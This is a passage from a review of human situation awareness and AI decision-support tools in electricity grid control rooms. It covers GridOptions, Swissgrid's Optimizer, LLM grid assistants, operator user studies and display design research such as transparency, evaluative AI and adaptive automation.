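In *Situation awareness in power systems*, Panteli and Kirschen name insufficient awareness as a contributor to several major blackouts. The 2003 calls strongly support this for one blackout, because they record what operators believed beforehand, and the simulations identify an action that would have changed the outcome. The evidence for other blackouts is often weaker, and a tally of blackouts by cause can hide that difference.

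The task force's report labels events with their causes, and it uses the label "Inadequate Situational Awareness" for several kinds of failure. The label appears beside the operators' failure to follow up the telephone calls, the failure of the servers, and the IT staff's failure to tell the control room. A count of these labels would therefore combine mistaken beliefs, broken computers and poor communication.

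Hindsight is also a problem, because the calls to FirstEnergy seem to form an obvious pattern when printed in order. The operators received them over more than an hour, among other calls, and some of the information was misleading. At 15:20, AEP decided to treat the evidence of the trip at its own substation as a "fluke". At 15:45, a tree-trimming crew reported a fault on the wrong line, and FirstEnergy's operator could see power flowing on the line the crew named. The written record may also contain hindsight. One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but investigators could not tell whether he wrote the entry then or added it later.

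Companies also have an interest in how others classify a blackout. Agence Europe reported in *E.ON seeks to clear itself* (2006) that E.ON attributed the 2006 disturbance mainly to "errors of human assessment" and ruled out a technical failure. That explanation directs attention to the people on shift and away from the company's tools and its arrangements with RWE.

Investigators study the days when the grid failed. FirstEnergy's alarms had also stopped on earlier days, without a blackout. If operators often lose track of part of the grid and usually recover, then how often lost awareness appears in blackouts is weak evidence of how much it raises the risk. A fairer study would include afternoons with and without a blackout. Coders would judge what each operator knew from calls and screen records that stopped before the outcome, without being told how the day ended. Researchers could then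 check whether those judgements predicted which grids failed.

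## What do AI tools do in grid control rooms, and how have operators fared with them?

*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Cremer, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 110 people who use or develop machine learning for grid operation. Roughly half worked for system operators and utilities, and the rest for vendors or universities. Of all respondents, 63% thought machine learning was important for operating the grid, specifically for improving human decisions and forecasting demand and renewable output. Half reported scattered interest and isolated prototypes with no common plan. The respondents already worked with the technology, so they were probably more enthusiastic about it than most control room staff.

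Since then, at least two transmission system operators have gone further. Swissgrid, the Swiss operator, lets software buy balancing power by itself. TenneT, the Dutch operator, uses GridOptions, which proposes switching plans for the next day. Little evidence has been published on how control-room operators work with such tools, and most of it comes from TenneT.

### Which tools are in use, and which are still research?

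Much of the newest research concerns language-model assistants. An operator might type, "What would overload tomorrow at noon if we lost the northern line?" The model turns the question into instructions for conventional grid software, the software does the calculation, and the model summarises the result. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviews several of these assistants. GridMind and X-GridAgent run power-flow and contingency studies from typed requests. Grid-Agent looks for violations of grid limits and works out remedies, and DrAgent analyses faults step by step so that operators can inspect its reasoning.

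Leaving the calculation to conventional software removes one source of error, but the model may still give the software the wrong line or hour, producing correct results for the wrong case, or leave an overload out of its summary. An operator who reads only the summary could miss either mistake, so the assistant would have to show which outage and hour it had studied.

These assistants are still some way from routine use. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first step, a connection that lets AI agents operate grid simulation software, and only outlines how to evaluate it. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) describe an assistant for transmission control rooms and note that some earlier assistants ran only on benchmark or synthetic grids. They have published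 their code and tests, and say that anyone applying the assistant to another grid would have to measure its performance there.

Some American organisations report practical experience. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a 2026 conference panel on the subject with the California grid operator CAISO and two research organisations. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which demonstrates its own Operator Assistant at trade shows, so independent trials would be better evidence of how operators fare with such tools.

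The table sorts the tools by the stages of automation they cover.

| Tool | What it does | Stages covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning forecasts | Predict quantities such as demand and renewable output | Analysing information | Considered important in a 2024 survey |
| Swissgrid's Optimizer | Predicts imbalances and activates balancing power | All four | In operation since 2025 |
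| TenneT's GridOptions | Lists switching plans against congestion | Acquiring and analysing information, and suggesting actions | In the control room, but still at an early stage in October 2025 |
| TenneT's exact topology planner | Finds the best trade-offs among switching plans | Analysing information and suggesting actions | Tested on operational data, June 2026 |
| GridMind, X-GridAgent, DrAgent | Run grid studies or analyse faults | Mainly analysing information | Research, reviewed in July 2026 |
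| Grid-Agent | Finds violations and works out remedies | Analysing information and selecting actions | Research, reviewed in July 2026 |
| Mylonas and colleagues' assistant | Answers requests using a software model of the grid | Mainly analysing information | Research code, September 2026 |

The two tools in control rooms differ in who makes the decision. GridOptions leaves it to the operator, and the Optimizer does not.

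### Swissgrid's unused adviser became an autopilot

Swissgrid has to correct any difference between generation and consumption by activating control energy, reserve power that it buys from suppliers. Operators must predict how large the imbalance will be and choose the cheapest offers. They have the data they need but often lack the time to analyse it during a busy shift.

According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the Optimizer began as an adviser. Operators hardly used it, partly because they doubted that a machine could do better at a job they had done for decades, and partly because using it took a lot of time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help in the control centre, which raised the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the adviser into an autopilot that decides how much control energy the grid needs and activates it without waiting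 for an operator. Operators still check the results regularly.

This is a case of disuse that the company ended by taking away the operators' choice. That may have been sensible. If the advice was good and operators ignored it because following it took too long, automating the last step saved money and work. But a higher usage rate does not show that the advice was good. Steiner, who works in Swissgrid's communications department, calls the tool a success but gives no figures for savings, errors or operators' awareness.

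The change also took the Optimizer from advising to acting. Onnasch and colleagues suspected that most of the harm from automation begins at that step. Swissgrid says its operators keep an overview of the grid. Swissgrid could test this in a simulator by switching the Optimizer off during a large imbalance and recording how quickly operators notice, how they expect the imbalance to develop and which offers they activate.

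### How GridOptions finds its plans

TenneT developed GridOptions for part of the Dutch 110 kV grid, where land is relatively cheap and developers want to connect many solar parks. The area has nine substations that operators can reconfigure. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* how the first version searches for "strategies", which are plans for how to arrange the substations at each step of the following day.

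The number of possible arrangements is large even in this small area. Suppose each substation had one coupler and could be split in five useful ways. GridOptions considers arrangements with at most three open couplers, so there would be

*1 + 9 × 5 + 36 × 5² + 84 × 5³ = 11,446*

arrangements. The numbers 9, 36 and 84 are the ways of choosing one, two or three substations out of nine. Over 24 hours, with 100 possible outages to check each time, that comes to about 27 million calculations. With 18 substations instead of nine, there would be about nine times as many.

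The tool therefore starts with a fast approximation called DC load flow, which ignores voltage differences and reactive power. In this approximation, the effect of losing a line is a simple sum. If two lines have the same limit, then

*loading after the outage = loading before + share × loading of the lost line*

where the share is the part of the lost line's power that moves to the remaining one. In the training-simulator case from the first section, two lines ran at about 70% of their limits and the loss of one would have left the other at 134.8%, so the share was about 93%. The software can reuse such shares for every hour of the day, which is much faster than solving the whole grid again. It also discards arrangements in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid, and those that leave fewer than two lines or transformers on a busbar.

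Next, the tool looks for arrangements that stay within the security limits for many hours in a row. It picks the longest-lasting one first, then repeatedly finds the hour with the fewest choices so far and picks the longest-lasting arrangement for that hour. The developers named this step after the game Tetris.

The remaining arrangements form a network of possible paths through the day. Each step along a path has a cost that depends on five objectives:

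- low loading with the grid intact
- low loading after the worst single failure
- few moments at which operators have to switch
- few open couplers
- few changes from one arrangement to the next

A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the path with the lowest weighted total. But nobody can say exactly how many percentage points of loading one switching action is worth, so the tool tries many random sets of weights and keeps the best plans for each.

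An invented example shows why the weights matter. In each of a day's three periods, operators can keep a substation whole or split it. The most heavily loaded line reaches 80%, 98% and 85% of its limit in the three periods if the substation is whole, and 78%, 80% and 83% if it is split. A plan's score is the sum of its three loadings plus penalties for each change during the day and each period spent split, and a lower score is better.

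| Plan | Sum of loadings | Changes | Periods split | Cost with charges of 1 and 5 | Cost with charges of 10 and 5 | Cost with charges of 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never split | 263 | 0 | 0 | 263 | 263 | **263** |
| Split in the second period only | 245 | 2 | 1 | **252** | 270 | 275 |
| Split all day | 241 | 0 | 3 | 256 | **256** | 271 |

Each of the three plans is best under one set of weights, and the other five possible plans are never best. A tool with fixed weights would show the operator only one of the three and hide a judgement about how much a switching action matters.

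The search produces far more plans than anyone could read. GridOptions groups them by the substations they use and keeps a few from each group: the best on each objective, the best on average, and some that need little switching. There are usually four or five groups, which leaves 20 to 30 plans for the day. TenneT's normal operations software then checks these with a full AC load flow, without the simplifications of the first step.

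Operators see the result as a table. For each plan and hour, it shows the highest loading with the grid intact and after a single failure, the number of substations that need changes, and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark the hours that exceed warning thresholds. The default plan, with every coupler closed, appears beside the alternatives, and operators prefer it when it is feasible. They can also open detailed results for any hour and drawings of the switches.

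None of these steps involves learning from data. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a way to speed up later versions. GridOptions is AI in the broad sense that includes automated search, so operators' experience with it is little evidence of how they would cope with a learned model whose reasoning nobody can trace. The objectives also leave out voltage, which the developers list as a possible extension, so a plan that looks excellent in the table could be a poor choice on a day like 28 April 2025 in Spain.

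### Why operators saw the same plans every day

The developers report that fairly simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%, enough to bring a line from 108% of its limit to below the limit. The plans also did significantly better than the ones operators often considered. They left a detailed analysis covering many congested days to a separate article.

TenneT's first deployment showed operators a fixed shortlist of plans rather than a new set each day. The full search took too long, and operators would have had to understand every unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it, which the developers feared would overload them. Each day, the tool calculated how the listed plans would perform under the new forecast. The developers ran the full search separately on past days and updated the list about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

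A fixed list lets operators build what Endsley calls a mental model of each plan, including how power moves when they open a particular coupler. But the list may not include the best plan for an unusual day, when operators most need help.

Faster methods have since removed part of the reason for the list. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, treat consecutive hours with the same arrangement as one block. If operators switch at most three times in 24 hours, there are only 2,048 ways to divide the day into blocks, however many arrangements the grid allows. On data from a highly congested Dutch day, the method found the complete set of best trade-offs in under three minutes, once the load flows had been calculated. It also found plans with little switching and no calculated overloads. An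 evolutionary search, which improves plans by repeated variation and selection, had missed these plans.

Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare their method with GridOptions directly. They use the DC approximation and treat the forecast as certain, and they warn that a plan without overloads in this approximation may still have voltage or stability problems. A faster search also doesn't help operators understand an unfamiliar plan more quickly, so the developers' second reason for a fixed list still applies.

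### What the user study measured

The main published user study of AI in a grid control room is also about GridOptions. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator had a separate session in the control room, filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance, and worked through 11 small tasks with the tool.

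None of the eight operators failed a task, and four completed every task without help. Two asked a question only about the substation drawings at the end, and the other two needed help more often. Three operators then used the tool freely on a few larger tasks and rated its workload and usability. The researchers chose two of them because they had done very well in the first session, so that unfamiliarity would not affect the ratings, and the third because that operator had done less well.

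| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match between expected and actual steps | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

The task score is good evidence that these operators could navigate the tool. Every user was tested, so the score does not reflect only enthusiasts who volunteered. But success meant taking known correct steps, so an operator could score 100 by opening the right tables in the right order without understanding why a plan relieved the congestion.

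The workload score of zero is harder to interpret. All three operators put the tool at the bottom of the scale, which could mean that the tool was easy to use or that the tasks were undemanding. Viebahn and colleagues say that a more stressful situation might give a different result. The lowest of the positive ratings on the usability questionnaire, at 3 or 4 out of 5, was for how well integrated the tool was.

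A trust score of 69 does not show whether the operators trusted GridOptions too much, too little or about the right amount. The questionnaire asked about general confidence in AI tools and willingness to use them, and the operators were mostly unfamiliar with such tools and neutral about relying on them. To judge their trust in GridOptions, the researchers would have needed to know how often its plans were poor and whether operators noticed.

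The sessions included no cases in which GridOptions offered a worse solution, and Viebahn and colleagues name this as a gap for later studies. The study also did not measure situation awareness or compare operators who had the tool with operators who did not. It therefore cannot show whether GridOptions left operators knowing more or less about the grid, or whether they made better decisions with it.

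The researchers mapped 20 steps in the use of the tool. In the last two, the operator opens the substation drawing and reads off the exact switching actions. Operators sometimes skipped these steps because they already knew the actions. The researchers attribute this to experience, which is plausible when the same plans come up every day. But if a monthly update changed one switch in a familiar plan, an operator who skipped the drawing might not notice. Researchers could test this by introducing such a change and recording who catches it. The experiment with radiologists showed that seniority alone is not much reassurance.

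### GridOptions during a working shift

The study took place in the control room but used prepared tasks. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight TenneT operators at work over two half shifts, including the handover between crews, and spoke with four of them. GridOptions was then one of many information sources, alongside the live grid display, market prices, maintenance schedules and a public rain radar. Operators compared its proposals with their own judgement.

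They did this kind of checking constantly. Koster found that operators formed a theory about what was happening and then looked for confirmation in other systems. If a forecast predicted congestion, for instance, they might check whether electricity prices would lead producers to reduce their output anyway. This is close to what Endsley means by active processing, and a tool could weaken it by presenting a finished answer.

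In one episode, the loading of a grid branch rose to 110%. The operator began preparing a backup plan and opened the forecast, which showed no congestion there. When the loading reached 120%, he worked out two ways to reroute the power and tested both with a contingency study, but neither solved the problem.

GridOptions could have done little to warn him, because it works from forecasts. Its plans help only with congestion that is in the forecast, and Koster found that forecasts ran only every one to three hours and often did not match live conditions. The tool can also make a forecast error harder to recognise. An operator may doubt an odd solar forecast, but the same error could appear in the GridOptions table as a reassuring row without any red. Koster makes the related point that each layer of processing takes operators further from the details they need for checking.

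These observations cover one working day in one control room and do not measure how much operators knew. They show that operators spend much of their effort finding out why the grid differs from the forecast, a task the user study did not include.

### Have later trials filled the gap?

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control, is the most likely source of better evidence. It also supported the GridOptions study. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, covers the project up to September 2025. By then, the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, and had planned human evaluations of workload, trust, usability and collaboration. The report contains no results from trials with operators.

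The project's publications have the same emphasis, as most of those that CORDIS lists concern algorithms, such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error in a simulated grid. Only the GridOptions study has a title that describes an evaluation with users of a grid tool. The project has also led to AINETUS, an open-source grid assistant. LF Energy, the foundation that hosts it, says that its displays let operators understand grid conditions and AI recommendations at a glance. A freeze test could check this claim about situation awareness.

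TenneT's later work has not filled the gap either. Koster designed an interface in which operators and AI would develop plans together. Experts and developers reviewed it, but operators did not test it, partly because staff shortages left them little time. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) still describes the deployed tools as one-way assistance.

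The staff shortage is a serious obstacle, because a small team of senior operators cannot easily leave their desks for several days of simulator sessions. Training days might be the best opportunity, since operators have to attend them anyway. TenneT employees took part in all of this work on GridOptions. They know the control room well, but a study by people with no stake in the tool would be more convincing.

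Operators' expectations are weaker evidence. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a Swedish thesis based on interviews and questionnaires, reports an expectation that automation will make transmission operators' tasks more passive. This agrees with Endsley and Kiris's explanation of the out-of-the-loop problem, but an expectation cannot show how much awareness operators would lose.

### What happens when many companies use AI?

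Each of these studies looks at one control room, but a grid depends on the decisions of many companies. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, simulates what happens as more of these companies adopt AI. It models power generators and the load aggregators that supply electricity to consumers, but not control room staff.

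The players take turns to change how much power they produce or consume. Generators want low costs and aggregators want high revenue, and all of them pay a penalty if total production and consumption do not match. A player usually picks the most profitable option but sometimes picks a worse one. The probability of choosing option *a* is

*exp(T × u(a)) / sum of exp(T × u) over all available options*

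where *u* is the option's payoff and a higher *T* makes the best option more likely. In the main experiment, players with AI could choose from every possible level of output or consumption. Players without it could choose only levels close to their current one.

With three AI users among the generators and three among the aggregators, the players' combined payoff rose quickly to its highest level and stayed fairly stable. With six or more in each group, it rose even faster, but more of the simulations then dropped to a much worse state. Tapia and colleagues attribute these drops to rare bad choices. Players without AI can make only small mistakes, which the others can offset, but a player with AI can jump from one extreme to the other, and the next players may be unable to compensate.

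Suppose three options have payoffs of 0, −1 and −5, and *T* is 1. A player who can choose any of them picks the worst about 0.5% of the time, so the chance of picking it at least once in 1,000 turns is more than 99%. If the worst option is unavailable, the chance is zero. If *T* is 2 instead, the player chooses more carefully, and the chance over 1,000 turns falls to about 4%. Such a player could have a wide range of options with much less risk.

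The main experiments varied one advantage of AI at a time. A wider range of options caused instability, but deciding faster, losing contact with the network less often and picking the best option more reliably did not cause the same instability. Real AI tools might combine a wider range of options with better choices, and the experiments do not show whether the better choices would offset the effect of the wider range.

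Caution is also warranted because Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on, and because their version has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. Restricting everyone to small moves made the simulations stable, but after 1,000 turns the combined payoff was well below that of the best mixed groups.

The paper recommends having humans oversee AI in critical infrastructure, or limiting AI to less critical positions. Its simulation supports limiting how far an AI system can move in one step, at least in this model. It does not test human oversight, because no player in the simulation can inspect or stop another's decision.

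## How can AI decision support be designed to keep operators aware?

Operators follow an AI tool's work mainly on a screen, so its design affects what they notice, understand and foresee. Proposals range from rearranging displays to moving tasks between person and machine during a shift. Researchers have tried several with nuclear operators, ship navigators and air traffic controllers, but have published almost no tests in grid control rooms.

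### Displays built around goals

Endsley and Debra Jones turned the three levels of situation awareness into principles for designing displays. They advise designers to group information by the operator's goals, even when it comes from different programs, and to show directly what the readings mean and how they are likely to change. This should help most when operators have all the readings but have not combined them.

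For the export line from earlier sections, a conventional screen shows 170 MW and 85% of the limit. A goal-based screen also shows that the remaining margin of 10 MW will last only five minutes. MISO's operators lacked this kind of help in 2003, when their screens listed the breakers that had opened but not the line they belonged to. In her 2018 talk, Endsley applied the same thinking to the automation itself, asking designers to make its mode and limits stand out. The solar controller's screen would therefore show how much more output the controller can cut.

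An air traffic experiment gives some support for such displays. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) describes how 48 people with air traffic experience used software that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. Their radar showed the traffic from above, and half of them also had a side view that showed height. After several blocks of perfect advice, the software sent an aircraft into the path of another. People with the side view coped much better with this first failure. They also did slightly better in routine work and scored higher on SAGAT. But each person can be surprised by a first failure only once, so each group supplied at most 24 observations, and the size of the benefit is uncertain.

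Goal-based displays take a lot of analysis to design, because designers must work out the goals and what each one requires. A calculated number can also look as certain as a measured one, so if the flow might rise by 1.25 to 3.3 MW a minute, the screen should show "3 to 8 minutes" rather than "5". A display that serves one goal very well can also draw attention away from another, as the sideways path on the pilots' display did near Cali.

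### Showing what the AI is doing, why, and how sure it is

Transparency should help operators who misread what an automatic system is doing, or who trust it too much or too little. Endsley says that to judge how far to trust a system in a particular situation, people need to know whether it is working, has good data, is operating in conditions it can handle, and will act in ways that serve their goals. FirstEnergy's operators could not tell whether their alarms were working.

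The most widely used design framework is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which researchers developed for military software. It has three levels, which a switching tool could apply like this:

| Level | What the interface shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The current plan | Open the coupler at North substation at 12:30 |
| 2 | The reasoning | The export line would reach 108% of its limit if the western line tripped |
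| 3 | The expected result and its uncertainty | 97% afterwards, or 112% if the sky clears completely |

Some experiments found that such information helps people tell good advice from bad. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, people directed unmanned vehicles with software that offered a preferred plan and a second plan, and was wrong in three missions out of eight. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 transparency experiments, six of which asked people to judge proposals. In several of these, more transparency led to more correct decisions about which proposals to accept. However, people have much more reason to read explanations from software that is wrong three times in eight than from a control room tool that is nearly always right.

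The results for awareness are weaker. Nine of the 17 studies measured it, and they found either an improvement or no effect. Twelve of the 17 used students or other non-experts. One study found that workload rose, probably because people had more text to read, and another found slower responses. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* reports a later experiment with 34 ship navigators, which is closer to professional work. According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency in collision avoidance affected awareness and task performance but not workload. However, the navigators had to look at the display because their task was to interpret it, while grid operators have other things to do.

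### What happened with nuclear operators

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the most relevant evidence, from three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The first two studied the automation of individual components, such as controllers and protection systems. Crews used either conventional displays or displays that showed, beside each piece of equipment, what the automation controlling it was doing. In the second experiment some crews also heard spoken messages about what had failed and why.

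Transparency helped crews respond faster to disturbances and notice more deviations, and they reported less workload. Awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the messages explained causes. But the researchers measured awareness with SART, a self-rating scale, so the improvement may partly reflect the crews' lower workload.

In the third experiment, software carried out the procedures for starting up the plant, and extra displays showed what the software had done and was doing. Crews with these displays were no more aware of the plant and did not achieve their goals more often. They also detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks. A likely explanation is that they watched the software's displays when they could have been watching the plant.

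A grid display that shows when a voltage controller has reached its limit, next to the transformer it controls, resembles the first two experiments. A separate window where an AI agent reports each step of a switching plan is closer to the third. Designers who add such a window should keep the readings the plan affects in the same view.

### Is transparency a free lunch?

Giving people back some of the work can keep them more aware, but it gives up some of the benefit of automation. Wickens suggests that transparency could improve people's response to failures without that loss, and calls this a possible "free lunch". His evidence is the air traffic experiment, in which the side view showed the traffic and not the software's reasoning. The experiment therefore supports better displays of the situation at least as much as it supports explanations of the AI. Wickens counts both as transparency.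 He also says that the full experiment, which would include a less automated aid that fails, has not yet been done.

Other researchers are more doubtful. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* that tests of the three-level model gave inconsistent results, with sparse, weak effects on awareness. They also noticed that designers put the same information at different levels, so two "level 2" screens may have little in common. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Particular designs may still help, and the nuclear results suggest which ones.

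Hiding automation can be far worse. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing thought pilots would never need to intervene and left MCAS out of their manual. Faulty sensors then triggered it on two flights, and both planes crashed as the pilots fought a system whose actions the cockpit did not explain. Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that everything should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects skids and saves many lives, and a driver in a skid has no time to read an explanation. Similarly, operators need to know promptly that a protection relay has opened a line, but they can read about its calculation later.

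Designers should decide which details every operator sees, rather than leave that choice to the operator through a "show details" button. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that greater transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but that letting them choose the level was no better than a fixed setting.

### Evidence for and against several options

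Giving operators a single recommendation encourages them to approve it. Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The person picks a hypothesis to examine, and the software provides the evidence for and against it. The software may also rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend any. This approach is meant to counter automation bias and passive processing by having the person do some of the reasoning.

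One way to express the evidence is the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, it is

*log [P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false)]*

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose an operator suspects that a meter is faulty. The meter at the other end of the line gives a different reading, which is 40 times as likely if the suspect meter is faulty as if it is not. But the suspect meter's reading has moved in step with neighbouring flows all morning, which is only a third as likely if it is faulty. The base-10 logarithms of these ratios give weights of +1.60 and −0.48. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they multiply the odds of a fault by about 13, so prior odds of 1 to 20 become a probability of 40%. The screen would show the operator both pieces of evidence and their weights, where an ordinary tool might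 report only that the meter is probably working.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a design of this kind. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone, and relied on the AI less. They also rejected good advice slightly more often than people who received a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tried a similar approach, with added text to make the evidence easier to understand, and found no significant improvement. Participants made little use of the evidence, and their thinking resembled that of people with conventional AI support. The two results suggest that the approach can work, but only if people engage with the evidence, which a screen cannot guarantee.

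Koster and colleagues say that GridOptions already offers evidence for and against options, and that this reduces both over- and under-reliance. The tool does compare many switching plans on several objectives, but the claim about reliance is not yet supported, because the published user study never presented a bad plan. An important difference from Miller's proposal is that operators compare plans the software has already selected. These plans are all for the same forecast, so comparing them cannot reveal that the forecast is wrong.

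Options become more useful when the operator can change them. In *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026) built a prototype in which a person reviews the switching plan for each hour, locks, edits or forbids parts of it, and reruns the search. They list 14 constraints on switching and say that optimisation software can directly handle only four. The other ten include short-circuit currents, the order in which switches must open, and whether staff are available.

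In their example, the software's plan for a test grid changed the arrangement nine times in 12 hours, which would have required 76 separate changes to substations and lines. From the sixth hour on, the plan alternated between two arrangements. Keeping one of them throughout those hours removed five of the nine rearrangements and raised the objective, which is mostly cost, by no more than 0.5%. An operator would recognise at once that the original plan was impractical. This was a demonstration, not an experiment with operators, but it shows why an Accept button alone leaves much of their knowledge unused.

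### Asking for the operator's own view first

Marot and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that operators who mostly verify recommendations are prone to anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first piece of information they receive. Before showing its plan for the export line, the tool could ask the operator to estimate how long the grid will remain N-1 secure. If the operator enters 20 minutes and the software has calculated five, the two estimates reveal a disagreement that the operator might never have noticed after reading the software's answer.

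In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other kinds of friction, a delay before the advice and a button people had to press to see it. Participants had to cut carbohydrates from meals. They over-relied on the advice less with friction than with ordinary explanations, but gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Friction that people can ignore, such as the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, seems to do little.

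Asking operators for their own assessment before showing them the software's can reveal disagreements, but it does not settle who is right. Suppose the operator is wrong in 20% of cases and the software in 10%, independently of each other, and two wrong answers always match. Out of 100 cases, they disagree in 26. The software is right in 18 of these and the operator in eight. The disagreements therefore reveal eight of the software's ten errors, but an operator who always sticks to the first answer would be wrong twice as often as one who always accepts the software's. The operator needs time to look into each disagreement. If both assessments rely on the same bad forecast, they may agree and both be wrong.

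Friction makes sense only where the operator has time for it. An operator planning for tomorrow can easily spare two minutes to think, but that delay could do serious harm when there are only 15 minutes to bring the grid back within its limits. Asking about every routine proposal would also teach operators to type any number just to dismiss the question, so designers could reserve it for decisions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse.

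### Moving tasks between person and machine

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does as conditions change. It is meant to prevent both overload and the loss of attention that comes from having too little to do. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes performance as highest at moderate workload. In a control room, software might handle routine voltage adjustments while the operator deals with a line trip, then hand them back when the workload drops.

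Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive values mean improvement.

| Outcome | Approximate average effect | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
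| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

An effect of 0.30 means the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of people without it. These figures are rough. All three intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which would be a surprising coincidence given that different sets of studies measured the outcomes. The safety category also mixes awareness scores with responses to failures, so it does not show how much awareness improved.

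The benefit seems to depend on what triggers the change. Johnson found the largest gains when the system responded to the operator's state, such as high workload, and smaller ones when it responded to events. Systems that stepped in when the operator's performance dropped had the smallest and least consistent benefits, and some people found these systems stressful. However, an operator's state is much harder to detect than an event such as a line trip. The physiological models described earlier predicted awareness only moderately well, even for people whose data they were trained on.

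When a line trips, the operator is suddenly busy and could use more help from the software, but also has more reason to stay closely involved because the grid has just changed. If the software takes over the voltage adjustments at that moment, the operator may not learn that voltages have begun to fall. Every transfer of work between the operator and the software can also cause mode confusion, because the operator has to keep track of who is doing what.

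Johnson recommends that the system show its current mode and the reason for any change, and let people override it quickly. Operators could also make the changes themselves, which would avoid surprises and let them practise in quiet periods. Almost nothing is known about whether either arrangement preserves skills, because only two of the 35 studies tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

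### One list of tasks in place of many alarms

Control rooms have added a new program for each new problem, and operators have to work out how the alarms and readings are related. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French transmission system operator RTE propose a single interface, which they call hypervision, that would group related information into tasks. For example, an operator would see one item, "possible overload on the export line at 13:00", instead of six alarms from three programs.

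In a 2022 paper, Marot and colleagues represent each task as a digital card in a list that the software orders by priority. The card holds a diagnosis, possible actions and the steps for carrying them out, and the operator's coworkers can see it too. The open-source program OperatorFabric already provides such cards. A shared card might have helped FirstEnergy's operators put their separate reports together in 2003.

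Ordering the cards is harder than it sounds. In an example from the 2020 paper, it is 7:00 and forecasts show two possible problems. One, at about 9:00, has three available remedies that can wait. The other, at about 8:30, has a single remedy that needs nearly an hour and a half to take effect, so the operator has a couple of minutes to decide. The useful deadline is

*time of the problem − time the remedy needs to take effect*

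A list sorted by severity might put the wrong card on top. An operator who waits until 8:00 to deal with the 9:00 problem will see from a new forecast that it has disappeared. The proposal lets operators reorder cards and create their own, partly so they can correct the software's priorities.

Hypervision could also cause new errors of omission. Operators who work through a list have less reason to look for problems that aren't on it, and an empty list could mislead them as FirstEnergy's silent alarms did. The list therefore needs a visible sign, preferably generated by a separate program, that it is still receiving data. Both papers propose hypervision, but neither tests whether operators who use it know more about the grid.

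### Should the AI work differently as time runs out?

TenneT's newer proposal combines several of these ideas. Koster and colleagues listened to operators think aloud in two sessions in TenneT's control room, and concluded that the operators' decisions depend heavily on how much time they have and how uncertain the forecast is. Operators have plenty of time a day ahead, when the weather is uncertain, but little time close to real time, when the forecast is more certain. The researchers therefore designed three patterns of interaction.

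| | Day ahead | Within the day | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
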